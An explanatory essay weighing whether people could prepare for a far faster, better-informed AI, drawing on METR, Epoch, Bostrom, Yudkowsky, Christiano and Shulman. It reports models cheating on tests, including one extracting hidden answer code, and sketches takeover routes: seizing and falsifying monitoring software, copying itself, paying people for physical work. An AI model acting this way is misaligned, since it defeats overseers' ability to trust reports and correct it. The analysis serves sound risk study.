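# Could people prepare for a much faster and more knowledgeable AI? The arguments, and the comparison with species that faced human expansion

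## What is being asked, and how far has AI come?

Some researchers argue that people could not prepare for an artificial intelligence (AI) that thinks far faster than they do and knows far more. They compare humanity's position with that of most animals when humans spread across the world, or with that of gorillas today, whose survival depends more on human decisions than on anything gorillas do. Others reply that people have an advantage those animals lacked, because they are building the AI themselves and so can see it coming, slow its development, and set up defences and institutions before it exists. Much of the disagreement is about facts, namely how fast such an AI would work, how suddenly it would appear, and how well societies have coped with new dangers. Some of it arises because the two sides use words differently.

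### Superintelligence and two kinds of speed

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought. The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the term into wide use. A chess engine beats every human player but falls far short of this definition, because it excels at only one thing. An AI that did every office job as well as a competent professional would fall short too.

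Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. In his example, a mind running at ten thousand times the speed of a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many fields, is far better than that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence works at least as fast as a human and is vastly smarter, so it has thoughts a person would not reach even with unlimited time. Bostrom expected that any of these could eventually build the other two.

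The forms matter because a defence against one may do little against another. A compulsory waiting period on large bank transfers removes much of the advantage of speed, but it doesn't help against an AI that has found a fraud no human examiner would recognise after a year of looking. Existing hardware brings the collective form closest. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research at about today's running costs, the computers available to a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading developers now employ researchers in the thousands.

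"Fast" causes more confusion than "superintelligence" because it can mean two things. Speed of operation is how fast an AI thinks and acts compared with a person doing the same work. Speed of arrival is how quickly AI abilities rise from roughly human level to far beyond it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the two models on 9 November, gives small examples of speed of operation. Anthropic claims that the models produce output up to 30% faster than the previous versions, and it sells a "fast mode" that generates text up to 2.5 times faster again, at twice the price. The gap of about ten weeks between the previous versions and these relates to speed of arrival.

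How quickly AI arrives and how quickly it operates are different questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the other. People would have thirty years to prepare for an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than they do if it took thirty years to arrive. Step-by-step progress so far also doesn't mean that people will be able to keep up with AI, because an AI that arrived gradually could still finish an attack before anyone had read the first alert. Warning time, the interval between the first clear sign of a danger and the point after which people can no longer prevent it, depends mostly on speed of arrival and on whether anybody acts on the sign. Speed of operation determines what people can do once an encounter has begun. The two speeds are connected in one way, because AIs that do research quickly could shorten the time until their successors arrive.

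### The argument that preparation fails

Written out in steps, the pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence thinks and acts far faster than people, and knows far more.
2. Its aims conflict with theirs.
3. People can neither foresee its moves nor answer them in time.
4. So whatever people prepare beforehand fails.

The outcome it predicts is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advises the US government's AI standards centre and sits on OpenAI's board, gave a current version of the premises in a public lecture in Toronto. BetaKit (2026) reported him as saying that, if progress since 2018 is a guide, there could be billions of AI systems in four years, each better than the best people at any task, much faster at thinking and relentless in pursuing its goals. He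 saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He also doubted that people could easily agree to shut such systems down, especially if the systems worked to disrupt the agreement. His remarks support the premises but stop short of the conclusion, because he described a high risk, which preparation might lower.

The question of preparation assumes that a superintelligence's aims would conflict with people's, because nobody needs defences against one that wants what people want. That assumption is disputed. Those who expect a conflict point out that an AI with almost any goal would find resources useful and would have reason to avoid being switched off. They add that present systems already sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, as Chan and colleagues note. Those who doubt it answer that developers shape a model's behaviour by training,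 that models do as they are told most of the time, and that a badly trained system is very different from a rival with plans of its own. The rest of the argument assumes that the conflict is real.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that preparation will fail because the AI's moves can't be foreseen. Some measures do require predicting the particular move. A software patch, for example, helps only if somebody has found the flaw. Other measures work without such a prediction. An offline backup restores data whatever destroyed it, and a store of food helps after a blight, a war or a cyberattack. A pessimist can answer that an AI which knows more will find routes that the defenders never thought to close, including routes to the backup. Whether preparation works therefore depends largely on how many such routes there are and how far ahead the AI has to be to find them. The first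 premise doesn't specify the size of the AI's advantage. An AI ten times faster than its human adversaries and one a million times faster both satisfy it, but a defence that holds against the slower one may be useless against the faster one.

### Preparing, delaying and responding

People who reject the conclusion do so on different grounds, which they often run together.

Preparation means measures that people take before a superintelligence exists. It covers technical safeguards, laws, institutions and resilience, which is a society's ability to absorb harm from any source and recover. People can do this work at their own pace, without an opponent, but they have to plan for something nobody has seen.

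Delay, or a slowdown, means any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, from a cap on its rate to a full halt. Unless the halt is permanent, a slowdown leaves all the argument's premises in place and only postpones the arrival of much faster and more knowledgeable AI, so its value depends on what people do with the extra time. In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work to give safety measures time to catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

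Response means what people improvise once the AI exists and has begun to act. The AI's operating speed matters most at this stage. Most of the vivid illustrations in the pessimistic literature show a response failing, which leaves open whether earlier measures would have failed too. The line between response and preparation is not always clear. Chan and colleagues want governments to draw up measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because progress during an intelligence explosion (a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI) would be too fast for ordinary policymaking. Such a plan counts as preparation, even though officials carry it out later, because nobody has to invent it under pressure.

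### Where AI stands in late 2026

How much time people have left to prepare depends partly on how good AI already is. The best-known measure is the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's staff estimate how long each of a set of software tasks takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon reflects the difficulty of the tasks, and the AI may finish them in far less time. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more since May 2026, but METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

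The ceiling comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or longer. Those times were measured for five of the 31 tasks and estimated for the rest. By February, METR (2026) was calling the enlarged set "nearly saturated". Cheating is a second problem. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one case, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how the testers scored such attempts.

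The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on 29 November, varied the assumptions about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's own November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

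The research group Epoch AI has a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, scores 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic followed with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. On one test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra costs less than a third as much per task as its predecessor, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the two new models score the same on the index.

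The share of AI research that AI performs matters more for warning time than any test score. Chan and colleagues collect the laboratories' own reports. At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development with people supervising only at a high level, and by August it carried out 26%, though Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, one level below "Critical", according to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

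METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside check on such claims. A small team spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the gain. It would not have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3, according to a passage reproduced in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

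Staff at the company reported far larger gains for themselves than the company's pace would suggest. The Indian Express reports, based on interviews and informal polls, that those with access to its best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. Either people overrate the help they get, or most of it goes into work that was not holding progress back. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment that does not rely on self-report, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and it compared one AI with another rather than with unaided work.

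Evidence from ordinary work is less dramatic. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI can finish inside those companies are much shorter than METR-style charts imply, and that the gap is widening. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, and METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks, so both findings may be right. AI may be improving quickly where success is easy to check and more slowly where the work is messy. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

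None of these systems is a superintelligence, and whether they have reached general human ability is contested. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September that people might later see GPT-6 Astra as the model that reached it. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the model's score on a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments dropped from 99.9% to 62.7% without software that OpenAI had tailored to it. The most direct outside judgement of the danger from existing systems is in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

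## How would a faster, better-informed AI get ahead of people?

METR's reviewers judged the danger low for models that still depend on people for much of their work. The pessimistic argument is about a later AI that no longer depends on people in this way, and its proponents need to explain how speed and knowledge would give that AI an advantage. They describe four ways this could happen. A single AI could think faster than a person, many copies could work at once, the copies could share what they learn, and they could choose moves that nobody foresees.

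### Faster thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute base their case for very fast machine thought on hardware. They give the calculation in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If imitating one firing takes a thousand transistor operations in a row, a billion switches a second would be enough to imitate a million firings a second, ten thousand times the neuron's rate.

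Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a point about what physics permits. They concede that scientists don't agree on how many operations it takes to imitate the process that determines whether a neuron fires, but they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand in series. The calculation also leaves out the time a computer spends moving data between memory and processor, which often limits how fast present models run. It is a good reason to think the human brain is far from the maximum speed of thought, but it is not a good basis for estimating how fast any particular AI would be.

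Suppose a government holds a three-day crisis meeting about an AI that runs at 1,000 times human speed. During the meeting, the AI has 3,000 days to think, or about 8.2 years. At 10,000 times, it has 82 years. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise a similar worry about the pace of events, which they expect to be faster than human institutions were designed for, leaving no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

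Present models are far below those ratios. They produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and Chan and colleagues equate 500,000 tokens with one researcher's eight-hour day. At 100 tokens a second, a rate assumed here for illustration, a model would produce that many in 83 minutes. That is about six times human speed, so the three-day meeting would give the model the equivalent of two and a half weeks. If a fast mode like Anthropic's multiplied the assumed rate by 2.5, the same output would take 33 minutes.

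Even a factor of six may be too high for real research. The 500,000 tokens are an average from a benchmark of AI research tasks in which the models had up to eight hours per run. A model that used the full eight hours therefore averaged only about 17 tokens a second, presumably because it spent much of the time waiting for code to finish, and thinking faster would not have shortened that wait.

### Many copies

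A developer can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the resulting workforce using OpenAI's hardware, which they believe can generate on the order of 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. If one day of a researcher's work takes 5 × 10^5 tokens, that output equals the work of twenty million researchers. They allow for the number of tokens per day of work being about ten times higher or lower. The table also applies this range to the assumed generation rate.

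| Tokens per researcher-day | Time needed at 100 tokens a second | Speed compared with a person | Researcher-equivalents from 10^13 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 8 minutes | 58 times | 200 million |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 6 times | 20 million |
| 5,000,000 | 14 hours | 0.6 times | 2 million |

The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing to run than today's models. If it needed a hundred times as much for the same work, the estimate would fall from twenty million researchers to 200,000.

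The twenty million already includes the speed advantage, so multiplying the two would count speed twice. At 100 tokens a second, a copy running nonstop generates 8.6 million tokens a day, enough for about 17 days of a researcher's work. Ten trillion tokens a day would therefore come from roughly 1.2 million copies, each doing the work of 17 people.

Chan and colleagues took their method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch converted tokens into human work in two ways. The first was based on the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would imply 80 million workers. The second was based on METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for each hour of human work, which implies between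 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch also mentions an older approach that compares OpenAI's computing power with an estimate of the brain's and gives only about 100,000. None of these figures shows how many employees AI could replace today, because there is much that current systems can't do at all.

The argument holds even at the low end of this wide range. Epoch puts the total staff of the leading AI laboratories at around 10,000, so even the lowest figure would give one company ten times as many expert workers as those laboratories combined. With that many workers, the AIs might not need to be brilliant. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources, which would be enough to give them the advantage if they coordinated.

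How much a large workforce achieves depends on the job. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell warns that progress may be limited by how well anyone can divide the work of millions of virtual researchers, coordinate it and combine the results. Searching a million separate programs for flaws is almost perfectly divisible because no searcher has to wait for another, while designing one complicated machine is much harder to divide. Defenders should therefore expect a large AI workforce to gain an advantage first in tasks like finding software flaws.

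### Shared knowledge

A surgeon takes many years to train and can pass on only part of what she knows. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, so every copy has the same skills from the moment it starts. Yudkowsky and Soares add that copies could "trade experiences". Epoch argues that if millions of digital workers learned from their work in the real world and pooled the results, AI systems would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. A million copies that each spent one day in a different workplace would together gather more than 2,700 years of experience.

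Copies of an AI may not pool what they learn. A present-day model generally keeps no lasting memory of a task unless its developer trains a later version on the records or the copies leave one another notes, as OpenAI's agents did on a makeshift message board during the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Copies of one model also have the same blind spots, so a trick that deceives one will probably deceive the others. This helps a defender who can study a captured copy at leisure.

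People may also fall behind because their knowledge shrinks. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, imagines a world in which AI systems already design and run factories and data centres, write most code and make most trades before anything goes wrong. The systems have seen far more data about their fields than any person has. Fewer and fewer people understand what the systems are doing, so people judge them by results and rely on other AIs to watch them. When something does go wrong, people find it harder to notice and intervene.

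In that world an AI has little need to break in from outside. Christiano expects AI systems acting together to become capable of taking over even in futures that go well, and he thinks the main question is whether they would want to. In 2023 he also thought people would probably be all right if every existing system built with deep learning, the technique behind present AI, turned on them simultaneously. His account implies that people would lose their understanding partly by choice, since a society could keep trained staff and manual controls in critical services if it accepted some loss of efficiency.

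### Moves that nobody foresees

An ordinary chess player facing a top program can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict any of the moves that will beat them. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* rates the program Stockfish at 3700, against a human record of 2882. That 818-point gap gives the record holder, Magnus Carlsen, an expected score of about 0.9%. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used the same system to estimate a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Carlsen, but warned that it is crude for such large gaps.

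The formula works without any information about moves because a stronger player has many ways to win and, when an opponent blocks one, can find another. An opponent who could reliably predict the stronger player's moves could play them too, and would be just as strong. So being unable to describe how an AI would win is poor evidence that it would lose.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this argument to the researcher Carl Shulman in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Shulman replied that a weaker chess player can still describe much of how a stronger one plays, such as building up a better position first and converting it into captures later. In the same way, people can describe the channels through which an AI might gain power, such as cyberattacks, control of robotic equipment and bargaining with human factions, though they can't know which software flaw it would use or the DNA sequence of a weapon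 it might design. Shulman also thinks that if a takeover is likely, it shouldn't be hard to sketch several rough but coherent ways it could happen.

A list of specific attacks is therefore a weak basis for planning defences. It is more useful to protect the points that many different attacks would have to pass through. Shulman's main example is the software that trains and monitors AI systems. An AI that broke into the computers running this software could falsify the reports meant to reveal its behaviour, so securing those computers helps against a wide range of later plans.

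The chess prediction also assumes that the two sides start from equal positions. A small handicap may not be enough for the weaker player to win, since the program Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 despite starting two pawns down. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the effect of a larger one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, has an estimated rating of 3500, and a pawn is worth about 200 points. Without its queen, AlphaZero would drop to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably. This extrapolates from the value of one pawn to that of a queen, so the exact result isn't very reliable, but some handicap must be large enough for the grandmaster to win.

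People would begin a conflict with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the armed forces. This is like starting a chess game with extra pieces, but nobody knows how large the advantage would be, and in Christiano's scenario people give up much of that control before the conflict starts. A chess player also knows every legal move, whereas an AI might use some fact of physics or psychology that people haven't discovered. The Stockfish post argues that some people understand certain positions better than the program does but still lose to it. Similarly, an AI might win without meeting the full definition of superintelligence.

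### "That Alien Message"

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story written long before the book, combines several of these mechanisms and makes humanity the faster side of the encounter. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker one at a time, about once a second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. People read the changes as binary digits. After six weeks they have about 4.2 million, which form a grid, and then the flickering stops for ten years. Each grid turns out to be one frame of a moving picture from a universe with different physics. By the third frame, physicists have worked out much of how objects there move.

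The senders turn out to be rather dim aliens who are running humanity's universe on a computer. They are so slow that a million years pass before they explain how to reply. People spend the time studying alien psychology and agree to pretend to be stupid. They talk the aliens into giving them internet access, break into servers, solve the alien equivalent of protein folding, and send disguised orders to laboratories. Finally they pay an alien to mix the contents of some vials that arrive by post. The contents assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build better machines. The aliens never suspect anything, and the whole process takes three of their days from the first reply, or half a billion human years.

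Yudkowsky's main lesson is that a good reasoner could learn a lot from little data. Each binary digit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but a few million digits are enough, in principle, to pick out one possibility from an astronomically large number. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. This claim is about what the information would allow a reasoner to infer. The formal ideal he appeals to, Solomonoff induction, weighs every hypothesis a computer could express and needs unlimited computing power, so it is little evidence of what a real machine could do.

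Readers questioned the inference early on. One commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias argued that basic facts about a species and its planet would be consistent with a wide range of psychologies, and so wouldn't reveal how to manipulate it. This objection is weaker for present AI, because developers train models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models don't have to deduce human psychology from a few pictures. Another commenter accepted that the humanity of 2008 would be doomed once a hostile AI could contact it, but asked why the world of 2050 couldn't monitor its communications for such an AI.

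The speed advantage in the story is also far larger than in the hardware argument. Half a billion years in three days is a ratio of about 60 billion to one, about six million times the ten thousand to one that Yudkowsky and Soares derive from transistors. At ten thousand to one, the people in the story would have had 82 years to get from the first conversation to the last machine. The aliens also took no precautions, and connected an intelligence they didn't understand to their own internet. The story illustrates how an unprepared side could lose, but Yudkowsky didn't write it to test what preparation might do.

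### The case that no defence would hold

The book does make the stronger claim. Its sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose", and Soares told Yascha Mounk in an interview that if anyone builds an AI that is better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everybody on the planet dies. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends would tend to kill them as a side effect, not out of hatred.

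To argue that no defence against a faster, better-informed AI would hold, Yudkowsky and Soares start with human history, in which groups with the same kind of brain have dominated one another through fairly small leads in technology and planning. They argue that an AI's lead would be much larger and would grow quickly once the AI began to use it, so a strong advantage in one or two respects might be enough. *Resources for Chapter 6*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes trying to counter, contain or keep up with such an AI as "a dicey affair", which is milder than the chapter's title. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the only safe course is for nobody to build it, and they want a treaty banning it.

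Soares accepts that people sometimes prepare well. He told Mounk that the "Y2K" fault, which threatened to make computers misread the year 2000 as 1900, did little harm because people noticed it and worked hard to fix it beforehand. Programmers could do that because they had written the faulty code and could find it. An AI is produced by an automatic process that adjusts trillions of numbers until the model performs well, so when the model misbehaves, nobody can point to a faulty line. This makes an AI harder to repair than old software, but it matters less for defences outside the AI, such as backups or locked laboratories.

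The defenders might have powerful AI of their own. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that a well-known scenario gives only one side the benefits of AI. In that scenario, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities and kills almost everyone. Yudkowsky answered such hopes in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots, and why nobody had built it before the delusions appeared. His example shows that defences don't arrive automatically, but people who set out to build them early might still succeed.

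A reviewer for Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, partly because it is an open question whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That seems right. The mechanisms make it reasonable to expect defeat by an AI that is far enough ahead and already has access to what it needs. The conclusion that every defence would fail also assumes that the AI would be that far ahead when the conflict began, and that people would have no AI they could trust. The speed of transistors doesn't establish either assumption, though Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to fear that both are true.

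### What doesn't speed up

The main objection is that thinking is only one part of getting things done. Experiments take time, factories have to make things, lorries have to deliver them, and people have to agree to help. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl formulated for machines with many processors, shows how much this matters. If a fraction f of a task can't be sped up and the rest goes s times faster, the whole task goes 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times faster. If 10% can't be sped up, doing the rest 1,000 times faster makes the whole task only 9.9 times faster, and no speed-up of the rest can make the whole task more than 10 times faster.

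Yudkowsky and Soares accept that speeding up one part of a task has a limited effect if the other parts take as long as before. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip still takes 72 minutes. No vehicle could make the whole trip more than three times faster.

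Economists have a more general version of this argument, which *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies to AI research. If labour and capital are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other, unlimited labour with a fixed stock of equipment produces only limited output.

Chan and colleagues list scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulations as reasons why even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI argues that even if a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed worked on the design of a new rocket, somebody would still have to carry out physical experiments. Another Understanding AI discussion is about the AI's own upkeep. Few if any robots can repair overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables,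 so an AI that killed off the people who do would soon lose its electricity. That gives it a strong but temporary reason to keep people alive.

Even if an AI could work at most ten times faster than people, it could finish a ten-year weapons programme in one year. In a conflict, the time an attack takes matters relative to the time needed to respond, and parts of the response are slow too. If 10% of the time needed for an attack can't be shortened, and half of the time needed for defence can't, unlimited thinking speed on both sides would make the attack ten times faster but the defence only twice as fast. Biology may be such a case. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture and administer each vaccine dose.

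### Three ways round the slow parts

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an intelligent planner changes the task, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. The planner can search old data for an answer before running a new test, or train a robot's controller entirely in simulation. It can run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of a single slow, reliable test. It can also build a device that works whichever theory is true, as the designers of the GPS satellites did by allowing the clocks to run with or without Einstein's corrections. If such methods reduced the slow part of a task from 10% to 1%, the maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 100 times.

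The historical examples are weaker than the principle. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, was not confirmed until the eclipse observations of 1919, yet careful thinkers could already see that it was right because it explained the orbit of Mercury. But this is one theory that turned out to be true, and many other attractive theories have failed their tests. The Human Genome Project did most of its mapping in its last two years, after its methods and equipment improved, but the whole project still took thirteen years, only two less than planned.

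Simulation and better reasoning work well for goals that depend on well-understood rules, such as writing software, planning an attack or designing a machine from familiar parts. They help much less when nobody has recorded the necessary facts, such as how a new pathogen would spread through a real population. When they produce a design, somebody or something still has to build it.

An AI could use people and existing machines to build what it needs. In Yudkowsky's example, the helper is an alien who mixes vials. A commenter on Understanding AI similarly argues that an AI with access to money could pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. This could work for goals that a few helpers could achieve with ordinary equipment. The AI wouldn't have to build robots first, but the helpers would work at human speed, laboratories would take days to fill orders, and anyone involved might become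 suspicious. A few duped accomplices also wouldn't be enough to replace the entire workforce that maintains the power grid.

Two participants in the other Understanding AI thread disagree about how easily an AI could recruit people on a large scale. One points to conspiracy movements as evidence that people can be led to believe falsehoods and act on them. The second replies that most people in those movements were sincere believers, and that much of the appeal was the company of other believers, which might be hard to create from nothing with software. Neither considers that an AI could pay people, which wouldn't require them to believe anything.

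Some harm needs no physical work. An AI could steal money or secrets, copy itself to other computers, shut down services that depend on networks, or disable the programs that monitor it. Almost every step of these attacks can be sped up, so Amdahl's law gives people little protection. Chan and colleagues think that defences could also move at AI speed and might keep pace, although human procedures would still slow the defenders. Digital attacks alone could do enormous damage, but they wouldn't kill everyone or give the AI a way to survive without people.

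Speed and knowledge could still make the slow physical work safer for the AI. In Shulman's scenario, the decisive loss comes early, when AI systems gain control of the software meant to restrain them. People keep receiving good reports and may even expand the systems' role in industry and the armed forces. Factories and robots still take months or years to build, but people build them willingly and don't use that time to respond because they don't know they need to.

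## How much warning would people have?

In Shulman's scenario, people lose because they get no warning while they can still act. Whether they would get such a warning depends largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued about that for sixty years, mostly without data, though they now have a little.

### Fast, moderate and slow takeoffs

The idea that AI might suddenly become far more capable than people goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed people at every such task could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument doesn't establish how fast this would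 happen. If each design were much harder to find than the one before, progress could slow down.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguished three speeds at which AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, which would leave time for new laws and institutions. A moderate takeoff would take months or years, so people could respond, but mostly with arrangements they already had. A fast takeoff would take minutes, hours or days, and might be over before anyone noticed. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely. He described the rate of improvement as the effort and skill applied to improving the AI, divided by how hard the AI is to improve. Once the AI does most of this work itself, each improvement adds to the effort applied, so progress speeds up unless further improvement gets harder at least as quickly.

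People who expect an abrupt takeoff often point to chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and follows much the same plan, yet only humans have built spacecraft. A modest change in design can apparently make an enormous difference in ability. Bostrom also thought the gap in intelligence between a dull person and a brilliant one was small compared with the gap between a mouse and a person, so an AI that improved steadily might cross the human range very quickly.

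Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI extremely good at something valuable, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, because many people will be trying. Weaker AI would therefore transform the economy before superintelligence arrived. He answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology. AI developers aim at useful abilities from the start, so they should make the easy improvements early, a few at a time.

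Christiano defines a gradual takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires 19% growth a year, so even his gradual takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. He can consistently expect a gradual takeoff and also see a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

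Since 2018, developers have released long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, which fits his account. The order of events he predicted looks less certain, because AI companies have automated much of their own programming while world output still grows at about its usual rate. If an intelligence explosion began in a few laboratories under those conditions, AI abilities could rise step by step and still surprise everyone outside the laboratories.

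### The feedback loop as an equation

Good's argument needs a measure of how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Chan and colleagues supply one with a model from the economics of innovation. They write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour, and assume that software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The number λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. Like Bostrom's ratio, this expression divides effort by difficulty.

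Chan and colleagues then suppose that AI does all the research. Better software now means more research labour, because the same computers can run more copies of the AI or because each copy is more capable. The simplest assumption is that labour rises in proportion to software quality, so that E = kA for some constant k. The growth rate becomes

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so the growth rate rises only if r is above 1.

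The estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which uses historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which there would be no explosion.

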